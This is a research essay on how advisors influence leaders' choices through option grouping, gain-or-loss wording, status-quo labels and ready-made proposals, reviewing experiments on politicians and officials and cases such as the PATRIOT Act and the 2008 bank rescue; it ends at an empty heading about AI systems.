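David Bardolet, Craig Fox and Dan Lovallo looked for partition dependence in company budgets in *Corporate Capital Allocation* (2011). In the accounts of companies with several business units, they found that capital spending leaned towards an equal division among the units. The accounts alone could not rule out other causes, such as lobbying by the heads of weak units or headquarters spreading money around to keep the peace. They therefore also ran experiments in which experienced managers divided a hypothetical budget, with no unit heads to influence them. The allocations still depended on how the businesses were grouped.

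If these results carry over to governments, a reorganization can change how money is divided before anyone argues about priorities. A minister who splits a department in two gives it two lines in next year's budget, which could raise its combined share. The organization chart influences the chief here even though she sees every unit, whereas in Hammond's account it affected which options reached her.

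In a 2015 study, David Tannenbaum and colleagues sent seven descriptions of patients with respiratory infections to 166 primary care providers around Chicago and asked them to choose treatments from a menu. Of these providers, 84 replied. For patients who did not need antibiotics, one version of the menu listed over-the-counter medicines individually and grouped the prescription drugs together, while the other did the reverse. For patients who did need antibiotics, the versions differed in whether they grouped the narrow-spectrum drugs or the broad-spectrum ones, which kill more types of bacteria.

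The respondents chose the more aggressive treatments 11.5 percentage points less often when the menu grouped them than when it listed them individually. The true difference could plausibly be from about 3 to 20 points. The patients were imaginary, and half of the providers did not reply. But the respondents had the relevant training, the illnesses were common, and both menus covered the same treatments. This experiment is the closest of those on grouping to an option memo, where the reader chooses a course of action from a list.

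Advisors can group options to encourage more varied selections, as well as to favour particular options. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) describes a study by Feng and colleagues (2020) that grouped job applicants by criteria such as gender, nationality or university. People, including experienced human resources professionals, chose a more diverse group on whichever criterion the list used. A manager who wants more foreign candidates on the shortlist might therefore group the applications by nationality without recommending anyone.

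### Recent replications

Ding and Feldman repeated four of Fox and Rottenstreich's experiments with 603 Americans, after registering their plan. The original samples had only 42 to 144 people. Partition dependence appeared again in the questions about the hottest day and weekdays, and in questions about a women's lacrosse league and a job applicant. Participants had real information to use in the applicant question, because they knew the employer would hire 10 of 100 applicants and had read part of her recommendation letter. The effects were weaker than in the original experiments.

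Two of the tests, both about share prices, did not give consistent support. One asked for a probability, and the other was the only one of the four experiments that required a choice. Participants could take $10 for certain, or $50 if a named company's shares had the largest percentage rise that day of the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index. In 2003, 23 per cent took the bet when the wording suggested two possibilities, compared with 11 per cent when it suggested thirty.

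This failure matters for advisors because they need to change choices, not just estimates. Someone who cares only about the average payout will take the bet if she thinks her chance of winning is above 20 per cent. If the wording triples her estimate from 5 to 15 per cent, she still takes the $10. An advisor should find it easier to shift a budget, where every change in the estimate can move some money, than a decision about whether to go ahead. However, the respondents in Tannenbaum and colleagues' study did change their choices.

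Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found partition dependence when people divided money among beneficiaries, spread experiences over future periods or chose several items from a menu. In one experiment, people picked sweets from bowls and tended to spread their choices across the bowls. Reichelson, Zax and colleagues (2018), in *Partition Dependence in Consumer Choice*, ran three experiments based on the one with sweets and found that visual grouping did not reliably affect what people chose.

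In 2024, Li and Feldman reported successfully replicating the 2005 article, with mostly very large effects. Ding and Feldman contrast this with the failure of the sweets experiment, but the two results are compatible. According to Chambers's *Testing the replicability of diversification bias and partition dependence* (2022), Li and Feldman planned to replicate Studies 1, 2 and 5, while the sweets experiment was Study 4. Reichelson and colleagues say they do not question partition dependence in general. The sweets experiment may have failed because bowls on a table are a weaker cue than headings in a budget, or because most people already know which sweets they like.

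### How far expertise helps

Knowing the subject reduces these errors but does not eliminate them. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that when a fault tree had branches missing, people who knew more were more accurate and less biased, but still did not fully account for the missing branches. Fox and Clemen found in two of their five studies that partition dependence decreased as knowledge increased. Fox and colleagues found it was weaker among people with more experience distinguishing the options, and among those with stronger or more accessible preferences.

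Expertise in making decisions offers less protection than knowledge of the subject. In Fox and Clemen's last study, leading specialists in decision analysis, who help others estimate probabilities for a living, also leaned towards giving each category an equal probability. Presidents and mayors are more like these specialists than like the mechanics. They have made many decisions, but a memo may well concern a country or a technology that they know little about. The advisor who divides up the options usually knows the subject better.

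In the two studies in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, untrained people's probability estimates depended on how the possibilities were grouped, even when they gave a range instead of a single figure. This happened even though a range allows someone who knows nothing to answer "anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent".

The formula suggests a better remedy, which is to subtract one estimate from another. Suppose the mayor believes there is a 30 per cent chance that a bridge will cost less than $60 million and a 70 per cent chance that it will cost less than $80 million. If an analyst asks about each figure separately, each question has two possible answers, so the equal share is 50 per cent. If λ is 0.2, she will say 34 and 66 per cent. The equal share adds 10 points to both estimates, so subtracting one from the other removes it and leaves 32 points. Dividing this by 0.8,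 the weight on her own knowledge, gives 40 per cent, which is her true estimate of the chance that the bridge will cost between $60 million and $80 million. An analyst can estimate that weight by asking about enough cut-off points to cover the whole range of costs and adding up the differences between successive estimates.

Clemen and Ulu base their method on a property of this kind, which they call interior additivity, and report preliminary evidence that the method works. It requires a leader who has time to answer several questions, where a memo would normally include one.

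## Gain and loss wording among politicians, officials and experts

An advisor who lists every option and groups them fairly still has to describe what each one would do. The best-known test of how much the description matters is a disease problem that Amos Tversky and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. Participants choose between two programmes for fighting an outbreak that is expected to kill 600 people. One group reads the programmes' outcomes described as lives saved, and the other reads them described as deaths.

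| | Certain programme | Risky programme |
|---|---|---|
| Gain wording | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 will be saved, 2/3 chance that nobody will |
| Loss wording | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that 600 will |
| Outcome under both wordings | 200 live and 400 die | 1/3 chance that all live, 2/3 chance that all die |

Saving 200 people out of 600 is the same as letting 400 die, because anyone the programme does not save will die. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so they differ only in risk. Someone with consistent preferences would choose the same programme under both wordings. But *Choice in politics* (Kuehnhanss, Heyndels and Hilken, 2015) reports that in the original experiment, 72 per cent chose the certain programme when they read about lives saved, and only 22 per cent did when they read about deaths.

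Kahneman and Tversky explain the effect with prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and that each additional life makes less difference than the one before. The gain wording makes people start from everyone dying, while the loss wording makes them start from everyone living. Suppose the felt value of a number of lives is its square root. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth a third of 24.5, or 8.2, so the certain programme looks better. Counted as losses, 400 certain deaths are worth −20 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths is worth −16.3, so the gamble looks better.

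### Changing the words or changing the emphasis

Much of what people call framing in politics is not a framing effect in this strict sense. An engineer who says a bridge has a 95 per cent chance of lasting the winter, instead of a 5 per cent chance of failing, has changed only the words. If he writes a page about the jobs a new bridge would bring and one line about its cost, he has changed which considerations the mayor thinks about, which researchers call emphasis framing. The jobs are a real reason to build the bridge, so she may be responding sensibly, and a change of mind does not show that her preferences are inconsistent.

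Emphasis can also affect whether a politician reads a document. In experiments in Belgium, Canada and Israel, party leaders, ministers and ordinary members of parliament saw short summaries and said how likely they were to read the full information. They were more interested when the summary held politicians responsible for a problem, and when it described a conflict between politicians rather than a non-political one. Only opposition members were more interested in conflict than in consensus. The experiments measured stated intentions, but the results suggest that an advisor can win attention for one memo over another by choosing what to put in the first few lines.

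### Politicians and officials take the test

Political scientists often assume that elected politicians decide more carefully than their voters. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Nonrepresentative Representatives* by giving decision tasks to sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. Their *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* give results on the disease problem for 154 members of parliament (MPs) and 1,557 citizens of the same countries.

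Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (*Biased Policy Professionals*, 2019) gave a version of the problem to staff of the World Bank and the UK's Department for International Development. Weinberg (*Feelings of trust, distrust and risky decision-making in political office*, 2022) gave another version to MPs in the UK, Canada and South Africa. Kuehnhanss and colleagues tested a mixed group of students and professionals.

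| Participants | Chose the gamble, gain wording (%) | Chose the gamble, loss wording (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original student sample | 28 | 78 | 50 |
| 154 MPs (Belgium, Canada, Israel) | 41 | 80 | 39 |
| 1,557 citizens of those countries | 36 | 71 | 35 |
| 2,591 aid officials | 22 | 65 | 43 |
| 124 MPs (UK, Canada, South Africa) | 12 | 58 | 46 |
| 127 students and professionals | 38 | 70 | 32 |

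Gain and loss wording sways politicians too. In Sheffer and colleagues' study, it moved MPs 4 points more than citizens, a gap well within the margin of error. The Israeli MPs moved by only 16 points, but there were just 29 of them.

Unlike the original, the officials' version described a disease that would infect 12,000 people, not one that would kill them. The two wordings were therefore not perfectly equivalent, because a reader of the gain wording might think that people the treatment did not save could still recover. Banuri and colleagues argue that this reading would make the gamble more attractive under the gain wording and so shrink the difference in choices between the two wordings. The officials' result is also close to those of the two groups of MPs.

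The result for officials matters because they write option memos. An official who reads a scientific report about expected deaths may come to favour a bold response, and may then pass both the wording and the preference on to a minister without meaning to steer anyone.

Weinberg's MPs took the survey in December 2020 and January 2021, about ten months into the coronavirus pandemic, which may explain why so few would gamble with lives under the gain wording. Only 6 to 15 per cent of the MPs he invited in each country completed it, so those who did may not be typical.

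### Calling an option the status quo

An advisor can also influence a choice by describing one option as the current policy. Sheffer and colleagues asked 377 MPs to choose between two economic plans, one with 3 per cent growth and a 3 per cent budget deficit, and the other with 5 per cent growth and a 5 per cent deficit. Some MPs read that the first plan was the status quo, and others read that the second was.

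When the "3 and 3" plan was the status quo, 69 per cent of MPs chose it. When the "5 and 5" plan was the status quo, 66 per cent chose that plan and 34 per cent chose "3 and 3". Support for "3 and 3" was therefore 35 points higher when it was the status quo. Among citizens the difference was 28 points. MPs' attitudes to government intervention in the economy made no significant difference, and neither did versions of the task that implied more public accountability.

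The label contains information, so this is not quite a strict framing effect. Changing a policy takes time and money, and a plan already in force has at least proved workable. An MP who was nearly indifferent between the plans could reasonably keep the existing one. But this would explain a shift of 35 points only if a great many MPs were nearly indifferent.

Advisors often have some freedom to choose whether an option is labelled a gain or a loss. Suppose a school system received $40 million this year and prices are rising by 5 per cent. The status quo for next year could be the same $40 million or the $42 million needed to run the same schools. A budget of $41 million is an increase from $40 million but a cut from $42 million. Both descriptions are true, and the official who draws up the table has to choose one. Oregon's superintendents gained from a low fallback. Here, an official who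 wants more spending gains by describing the higher figure as normal, even though this doesn't change what happens if nobody acts.

### Does expertise help?

The survey of aid officials provides little evidence on whether knowing the subject protects people from the effect of wording. After controlling for the wording, Banuri and colleagues found no significant difference in overall willingness to gamble between officials who worked on health and the rest. Economists and more senior staff did not differ significantly either. But experts could be as willing to gamble overall as their colleagues and still respond more or less strongly to the wording, and the study does not report a test of that.

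Evidence on doctors is more direct. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker, Sox and colleagues (1982) asked people to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. The participants were 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients with other chronic conditions, and they read either the chance of living or the chance of dying. All three groups found surgery substantially more attractive when the figures gave the chance of living. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman reports that 84 per cent of the physicians chose surgery when they read that 90 per cent of patients survive the first month, compared with 50 per cent when they read that 10 per cent die in the first month.

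McNeil and colleagues also found that surgery gained support when they named the two treatments. A name can bring to mind things that the figures leave out, so this changed more than the wording. Calling an option "withdrawal" or "redeployment" in a memo may have the same effect.

Kuehnhanss and colleagues counted people as highly qualified if they had at least five years of university study and some work experience. They wrote three economic problems with the same structure as the disease problem. These were about a bailout of a European Union country, a trade agreement, and jobs in an industry facing liberalization. For each group, the table shows the percentage who chose the certain option under the gain wording minus the percentage who chose it under the loss wording.

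| Problem | Everyone | Highly qualified | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bailout | 40 | 52 | 28 |
| Trade agreement | 19 | 36 | 4 |
| Jobs | 26 | 11 | 39 |

The wording affected the qualified group more than the others on two problems and less on the third. With 59 people in one group and 68 in the other, these inconsistent differences are probably mostly noise, and they give no sign that qualifications reduce the effect.

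Two smaller studies found more favorable results for politicians. Linde and Vis (2016), in *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, tested 46 Dutch MPs and found that they departed from consistent choice in the direction that prospect theory predicts, but somewhat less than other people. *How politicians make decisions under risk* reached a similar conclusion about 32 Spanish politicians, who violated the standard theory of rational choice but appeared more rational than students. These samples are too small to outweigh the larger studies, but they are a reason to doubt the stronger claim that politicians are worse than everyone else.

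The political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared elites with the public on a much wider range of experiments. After correcting for multiple comparisons, he found a significant difference between the two groups' responses in only 19 of 162 comparisons. But Guntermann and Lenz (2022) point out in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* that only 28 of the treatments had a significant effect on the public and only 30 on elites. When a treatment affects neither group, we can learn little from their similar responses about how they would respond to one that works. This criticism applies less to the disease problem, where both groups' responses shifted a lot.

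### Can a group correct its members?

Presidents and ministers usually talk to other people before they decide, so Banuri and colleagues tested whether discussion reduces the effect of describing the same outcome as 200 people saved or 400 dead. At an annual retreat for economists from the UK aid department, 81 of them answered alone in the morning, then discussed the same problem in pairs in the afternoon and answered again. When answering alone, they chose the gamble 17 percentage points more often under the loss wording than under the gain wording. Discussion did not reduce this difference, which grew slightly but not significantly.

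Discussion did seem to help the economists with a different task, reading a table of results in which one policy had more successes than another but a lower success rate. In the main survey, 65 per cent of officials had read these figures correctly when they were about a skin cream, but only 45 per cent when they were about the minimum wage, a subject on which many had political views. After talking in pairs, the economists' accuracy rose by 12 per cent, although some of the gain may have come from seeing the problem twice. Banuri and colleagues suggest that discussion helps when there is a right answer that people recognize once they hear it, whereas a preference for the gamble cannot be shown to be wrong.

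Kertzer and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, ran three large experiments on foreign policy choices to study several biases that may make leaders more warlike, including a tendency to take risks when facing losses. Groups were as biased as individuals, whether they had a leader or decided as equals. Diverse groups did no better than groups of similar people and were slightly more prone to disagreement.

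A majority vote can magnify the effect. Suppose each member of a five-person committee has a 41 per cent chance of favouring the gamble under the gain wording and an 80 per cent chance under the loss wording, the same rates as the MPs in Sheffer and colleagues' study. If the members read the same memo and vote independently, the chance of a majority for the gamble is 33 per cent under the gain wording and 94 per cent under the loss wording. The difference between the wordings is therefore 61 points for the committee, compared with 39 for each member.

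Wording sways groups less when their members have read different descriptions. In *Political Preference Formation* (2004), the political scientist James Druckman reported that framing effects weakened or disappeared when people also read the opposite wording, or discussed the problem with others who had read it. The economists at the retreat had neither safeguard, since both partners in each pair had read the same version. The same is true of a cabinet whose members all receive one memo. If ministers get separate briefings from their own departments, one of them is more likely to mention the deaths.

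In political debate, people usually hear competing descriptions too. Across 138 experiments on political framing, which tested emphasis as well as strict wording, frames had a medium-sized effect on citizens' attitudes on average, but a small one when people saw competing frames. An advisor's wording therefore has the most influence when he controls everything the decision-maker sees, as in a secret meeting or on a technical subject that no newspaper covers.

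### What do readers think the numbers mean?

The psychologist David Mandel doubts that the disease problem reveals any inconsistency. Readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be, and "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will. The certain programme would then be better under the gain wording and worse under the loss wording, so it would be reasonable for readers to switch their choice. In experiments published in 2014, Mandel found that the effect disappeared when he made clear that the numbers were exact.

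One reply, noted by Kuehnhanss and colleagues, is Deborah Frisch's 1993 finding that the effect occurred even among people who agreed, on reflection, that they should treat the two versions the same. This is suggestive, but people may have read the numbers differently before they reflected. Chick, Reyna and Corbin gave a stronger reply in 2016. They taught participants the missing halves of the options, quizzed them on these, and still found robust framing effects. The two sides disagree about how often people misread the numbers, and neither has shown that misreading explains all of the effect or none of it.

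For an advisor who wants to influence a choice, it hardly matters whether a mayor changes her mind because she reads "at least" into a memo or because her preferences are inconsistent. The difference matters more to the mayor, because a misunderstanding is easy to remove. The engineer only has to write that exactly 200 people will live and exactly 400 will die.

### Tasks without consequences

Another objection is that an MP's survey answers have no real consequences, so the MP may answer carelessly. Kuehnhanss and colleagues reply that Monika Bütler and Michel Maréchal found the same kind of effect in a Swiss referendum, where the votes counted. This shows that framing effects are not confined to laboratories. But a voter may spend a few minutes on a ballot question, whereas a minister can spend weeks on a decision and ask for more information. And in the 138 experiments on political framing,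 framing had negligible effects on what citizens did, as opposed to what they thought.

Making politicians think about their voters does not clearly reduce the effect of wording on their choices. Sheffer and Loewen (2019) gave a version of the disease problem to 440 local politicians in the United States. The wording changed their choices, and reminding them of their accountability to voters made some of them more willing to gamble. According to Weinberg, these were the politicians who intended to run again.

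Party loyalty may be a better defence against the effects of wording. Weinberg gave his MPs two further tasks. In the first, they read that their party was doing better or worse in the polls than expected, then decided whether to speak on television in favour of a new protest movement. The risk was taken by 55 per cent of those who read the loss version and 47 per cent of those who read the gain version. In the second, they could vote for a risky economic package against their party's instructions, and 38 per cent did so under the loss version, compared with 33 per cent under the gain version. Neither difference was statistically significant. One South African MP explained that "on whipped decisions, there is no choice".

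The Dutch MPs in Linde and Vis's study showed the same pattern, with a significant effect on the disease problem but not on scenarios about votes. But these further tasks do not test wording alone. In Weinberg's, the two versions described different past expectations, not the same outcomes in different words. The results of these tasks show that a politician with a strong electoral or party reason to choose one option may not respond much to being ahead or behind.

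### How much could a memo writer gain?

Wording changed the share of people who gambled by 32 to 50 percentage points on the disease problem and by 19 to 40 on the three economic problems. The effect seems to be smaller when there is no gamble. In 1988 George Quattrone and Tversky asked people to choose between two economic policies, one of which had lower unemployment but higher inflation. That policy was chosen by 64 per cent of people when the figures showed unemployment falling from 10 to 5 per cent, but by 46 per cent when they showed employment rising from 90 to 95 per cent. Kuehnhanss and colleagues repeated the question and got 53 and 44 per cent, neither significantly different from an even split.

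An advisor to a single leader needs to know how likely the wording is to change her choice. Among the MPs in Sheffer and colleagues' study, 41 per cent gambled under the gain wording and 20 per cent avoided the gamble under the loss wording. If no MP would have gambled only under the gain wording, the wording determined the choice of the remaining 39 per cent.

An advisor might have roughly a 20 to 40 per cent chance of changing a leader's choice between a safe option and a gamble if the leader has no settled view and reads only one description. This is larger than the effect in Simonson and Tversky's experiment on the compromise effect, where adding a camera raised the middle one's share by 7 points. If the leader has already read the opposite description, or her party has told her how to vote, a few points would be a safer guess. No experiment has measured the effect of a real memo on a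 real president, so both estimates are extrapolations.

Wording also helps an advisor only if it favours the option he wants. Describing losses pushes people towards the gamble, while describing gains pushes them towards the safe option. An engineer who wants the mayor to choose a proven repair over an experimental one should therefore describe the journeys the proven repair will preserve. If he emphasises the journeys the town will lose, she may choose the experimental repair instead.

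## Ready-made solutions and the timing of decisions

Advisors often have a proposal long before a leader has a reason to decide, so they keep it ready and wait for a problem that makes the leader want one. For example, even a well-worded memo from an engineer about a bridge has no effect until the mayor has a reason to decide about the bridge.

### The garbage can

*A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972) describes organizations whose goals are vague, whose members do not fully understand how their work gets results, and whose participants come and go. Universities were the main example. The paper argues that in such organizations, problems, solutions, participants and occasions for a decision arrive more or less independently. It compares each occasion to a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have at the time. For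 instance, it describes a computer as "an answer actively looking for a question" and not just a remedy that someone finds when the payroll goes wrong.

They then wrote a computer simulation in which ten people face ten choices and twenty problems over twenty rounds. In each round, people work on whichever choice is closest to completion, and problems move to such choices too. A choice is complete when people have put in enough effort to deal with every problem attached to it. This can happen in three ways:

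- Resolution: people solve the attached problems.
- Oversight: people make the choice quickly, before any problem attaches to it.
- Flight: the problems move to another choice, which leaves this one easy to make.

Across 324 versions of the simulation, the organization on average made nine of its ten choices but left 12.3 of the twenty problems unsolved. Only about 40 per cent of choices solved any problem.

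These results follow from the rules of the program, so they are not evidence of how often real organizations behave this way. The simulation also leaves out the model's most famous idea, that people carry solutions around in search of problems. It contains no separate solutions to match with problems, only a number that determines how much of people's effort counts. The idea therefore rests on the studies of universities behind the model.

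### Three streams and a window

The political scientist John Kingdon adapted the idea to the US government in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarize his three streams in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*. The problem stream contains the issues competing for officials' attention. The policy stream contains the proposals that people inside and outside government are working on. The political stream includes elections and the national mood.

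A policy window is a short period in which a problem has attention and leaders can adopt a prepared proposal. A policy entrepreneur spends time, energy and resources promoting a change, and tries to join the three streams while a window is open.

Suppose the town's engineer wants a new bridge for $60 million, and the mayor isn't interested. The engineer works out the costs anyway, drafts a contract and revises the plan to meet his colleagues' objections. A year later a lorry breaks through the deck of the existing bridge, and the town closes it. The engineer tells the mayor that the bridge failed because it is worn out. The lorry was also overloaded, but blaming the load would suggest a weight limit, which costs almost nothing. The mayor faces an election in the autumn and wants to act, so the engineer hands her the draft contract that afternoon.

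The engineer started from a problem and attached his solution to it. An entrepreneur can also start from a political event, such as a change of government, and use it to sell a favourite proposal. *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process* (Hemesath and Wenzelburger, 2026) calls the first approach consequential coupling and the second doctrinal coupling.

He needed to prepare early because attention often moves to another problem before anyone can consider options from scratch (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016). They add that most windows close before anyone exploits them. According to a Commons Library summary of Kingdon, a window can close because the problem seems solved, the crisis passes, a key person leaves or no single alternative emerges. Opponents can use the last of these as a tactic. For example, someone who wants no new bridge can propose a ferry, a tunnel and a further study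 until the mayor's attention moves to another problem.

### Why a crisis favours a finished draft

Suppose repairing the bridge would be better value than replacing it, but nobody has worked out how to do it, and a proper plan would take twelve weeks. The town loses $2 million for every week the bridge stays shut, so waiting for the repair plan would cost $24 million. If both jobs take equally long, the mayor should accept the new bridge now unless repair would be more than $24 million better. Before the accident, when the bridge was open, a week's delay might have cost $100,000, and the same wait $1.2 million. With the bridge shut, the engineer's unchanged draft can be worse than repair by twenty times as much and still be worth accepting.

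The draft's advantage comes from the cost of waiting, which the mayor may well understand. She knows that a repair plan is possible, her preferences are consistent, and she has no divided council to manage. A superintendent has a similar advantage when voters face a bad fallback, but his comes from a legal monopoly on proposals, while the engineer's lasts only until somebody else finishes a plan. Standing military plans give generals the same head start. The mayor can reduce the engineer's advantage by commissioning rival plans in quiet times or by finding a stopgap. A temporary ferry that cut the weekly loss to $500,000, including its own cost, would reduce the engineer's margin to $6 million.

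During the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator, proposed that the government cover half of lenders' losses on certain modified mortgages that later defaulted. Phillip Swagel, then a senior Treasury economist, writes that Elizabeth Warren, who chaired the panel overseeing the bank rescue, conceded to Treasury staff that the plan would benefit banks more than homeowners (Swagel, 2009). He thinks she backed it in public because something had to be done and no other plan seemed to be available. Swagel opposed the plan, so he isn't a neutral witness to her motives. The Treasury still resisted it, which suggests that having the only draft is not enough when those who control the money dislike it.

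### Surveillance powers after September 2001

President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The speed suggests that somebody already had proposals ready. Global Issues' *The USA PATRIOT Act Was Planned Before 9/11* reports research by James Dempsey and David Cole, two critics of the act, who found that the Reagan administration had first proposed some of its most troubling provisions in the 1980s.

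Dempsey and Cole also describe an earlier case, in which Congress in 1990 repealed a law that let the government deport people for belonging to certain groups, then revived the idea in 1996, after the Oklahoma City bombing. The bombers were American citizens, so the government could not have deported them. Evidently an old proposal does not need to fit a new problem closely to be adopted.

The 1980s proposal supports the claim that officials reused old ideas, but not the stronger claim that they had a complete bill ready. eWeek quoted a privacy advocate who had heard from officials that drafts of the 2001 legislation were "changing hourly", and Senator Patrick Leahy was preparing his own version. By 28 September the privacy group EPIC expected Congress to act within the week.

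Some of the drafting was easy because it only extended existing law. According to the Department of Justice, investigators could previously get a court order to intercept phone calls in a passport-fraud case but not in a chemical-weapons case. Section 201 added chemical weapons and several terrorism offences to the list of crimes for which courts could authorize wiretaps. Closing this gap would not have stopped the September hijackers, who used no chemical weapons, but it may have been a sensible precaution.

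Congress also set several of the surveillance sections to expire at the end of 2005, a date it later postponed to March 2006, as the Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Act Sunset* explains. An expiry date weakens the advantage of the first draft because the old law returns if Congress does nothing. Supporters have to win another vote, after others have had years to prepare alternatives.

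### The bank rescue of 2008

The record for 2008 is better, because the officials who wrote the drafts later described them. After the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in March, Swagel and his colleague Neel Kashkari wrote a memo on what to do if the banks ran short of capital. It went through more than a dozen versions. In April they and the Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, took the plan to Ben Bernanke, chairman of the Federal Reserve, according to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*.

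They had solutions ready, but Swagel recalls that there was no prospect of Congress approving any of the four options. Paulson and Bernanke could ask for such a fund only by announcing that the financial system was about to collapse, and by then it might be too late. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September, and three days later the Treasury sent Congress its request.

| | Spring memo | Request of 18 September | Law and programme in October |
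|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the fund | $500 billion | $700 billion | $700 billion, half of it subject to a second vote |
| Possible uses | buy banks' bad assets, insure them, buy stakes in banks, or refinance risky mortgages | buy mortgage-related assets | buy mortgage-related assets, or any other financial instrument if stability required it |
| Treasury's choice | Paulson favoured buying assets | buying assets | $250 billion for stakes in banks |

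The House rejected the bill by 228 to 205 on 29 September, and share prices fell 8.8 per cent that day. On 3 October the House approved a revised bill by 263 to 171. Members had by then seen what might happen without a bill, but the Senate had also added tax breaks, so the fall in the market was not the only reason for the change.

The Treasury then put aside the option Paulson had favoured since the spring. Jester, Nason and Norton (2018) explain in *Bank Capital, Phase 1* that the banks held more than 20,000 different mortgage-backed securities and that the Treasury could not have run even test auctions until about December. The Treasury could, however, buy shares from any bank on standard terms, and each dollar of new capital would support $8 to $12 of lending. Officials designed the terms in ten days.

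Preparation therefore helped the Treasury ask for a fund within days, but the favoured draft did not determine how the Treasury spent the money. The other options in the memo and the broad legal wording that let officials switch to them mattered more. Jester and colleagues worked on the rescue and have reason to defend it. But they also say that putting government money into banks went against their deeply held views, so they had not been looking for a chance to do it. The idea of buying bad assets looks more like a solution in search of a problem, since Swagel says the memo grew out of repeated suggestions from people in the financial markets.

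An episode from that July fits Kingdon's theory better. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two huge mortgage companies, were in trouble, and on 13 July Paulson asked Congress for emergency powers to support them. He also asked for something the administration had long sought, stronger powers for the companies' regulator, including the power to take them over. The legislation became law on 30 July, and the regulator took over both companies on 7 September, much sooner than expected.

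Alternatives can remain scarce after an emergency has eased. In April 2009, six months after the rescue became law, members of the Congressional Oversight Panel (2009) disagreed about whether it was appropriate to present alternatives to the Treasury's strategy, although the panel's report did examine some.

### What reaches a president

A crisis can help an advisor only if the leader pays attention to it. Snyder (2025) listed every subject on the agendas of the 1,010 formal meetings held between 1947 and 1993 by the National Security Council, the president's main forum for foreign and military policy. The average meeting covered 2.7 subjects.

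International crises were under way during 901 of these meetings, but participants discussed a current crisis at only 236 of them, about a quarter. This may be an overestimate because Snyder searched the agendas for keywords. During the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948–49, for example, any agenda containing the word "Soviet" counted as covering the crisis. Presidents discussed more crises when their own party controlled Congress, which fits Kingdon's view that a problem needs favourable politics as well.

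Snyder also found that crises displaced other subjects. After controlling for the president, the year in office and other conditions, a meeting that discussed a current crisis covered 0.6 fewer other subjects, or about 141 fewer over the whole period. The raw averages are less clear. Meetings that discussed a crisis covered 2.2 other subjects, compared with 2.6 at other meetings during crises, but meetings in calm periods also covered only 2.2. If the effect is real, an official with a routine proposal has a reason to present it as part of the crisis response.

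Advisors can also reach a president outside the council. Lyndon Johnson, for example, discussed policy at informal Tuesday lunches, which the data exclude. Snyder's figures also cover only subjects, not the options presidents saw or chose.

The Berlin blockade shows how a solution can gain an advantage by starting before leaders make a decision. When the blockade began, General Lucius Clay started supplying the city by air without guidance from Washington. Four days later, the secretaries of state and defence gave President Harry Truman three options: withdraw, continue the airlift or prepare for war. Truman kept American forces in Berlin. Clay had not planned this result, since he recommended sending an armed convoy by road.

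### Can the theory predict anything?

The theory is popular. DeLeo and colleagues found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited Kingdon's book or later accounts of the theory, of which 334 applied it. But an earlier review, which they quote, found that researchers used the same words without sharing definitions. In *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, Cairney (2017) considers the theory's flexible concepts both its attraction and its weakness. A researcher can say that the streams joined if a proposal passes, or that the window closed too soon or the politics were not ready if it fails.

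Studying only successful proposals can make preparation look more important than it is. Suppose that in 80 of 100 crises somebody has a draft ready, and the government adopts a major new policy in 16 of them. In the other 20 crises nobody has a draft, and the government adopts a major new policy in 4. A researcher who looks only at the 20 new policies will find that 80 per cent of them had a draft ready and may conclude that preparation is vital. Yet the chance of a new policy was 20 per cent with or without a draft. To find out how often crises lead to change, and whether a draft helps, a researcher has to include the crises that led to no major new policy.

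This matters because people use the theory to give advice. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), for instance, draws on agenda-setting research to offer policymakers four strategies for getting ideas adopted. Such advice is useful only if the theory can predict what will work.

In *Methods and Best Practices in Multiple Streams Applications*, Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer state the theory's central claim as a falsifiable hypothesis that agenda change becomes more likely if a window opens, the streams are ready and an entrepreneur promotes the change. In *Of Barriers to Entry for Medium and Large n Multiple Streams Applications*, Engler and Herweg were still discussing in 2019 why so few researchers had tested the theory on larger samples. DeLeo and colleagues' 2024 guide sets out shared hypotheses and ways to measure each part of the theory.

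In *Testing the Multiple Streams Framework in US State Legislatures*, DeLeo and Chow (2024) tested all three streams and the role of entrepreneurs together. They used detailed reports from a news service to track the Massachusetts government's attention to climate change adaptation, and combined statistical analysis with a close study of events. They concluded that the theory was a useful guide, but that changes in the agenda came largely from the political stream, especially the election of a Republican governor. The study covers one issue in one state and concerns attention more than adopted policy, but it suggests that an advisor with a finished draft should watch elections as closely as disasters.

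Hemesath and Wenzelburger question whether a finished draft is necessary. They argue that when nobody understands a crisis well enough to have prepared for it, leaders improvise from simple rules, such as taking precautions before the evidence is in, and that leaders' values or national culture influence which rule they use. They derive hypotheses from this argument for others to test. If they are right, an advisor's stock of old proposals is most useful when a crisis resembles something people have already argued about, as the bank failures of 2008 did.

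## What AI systems do to options when they draft and summarise

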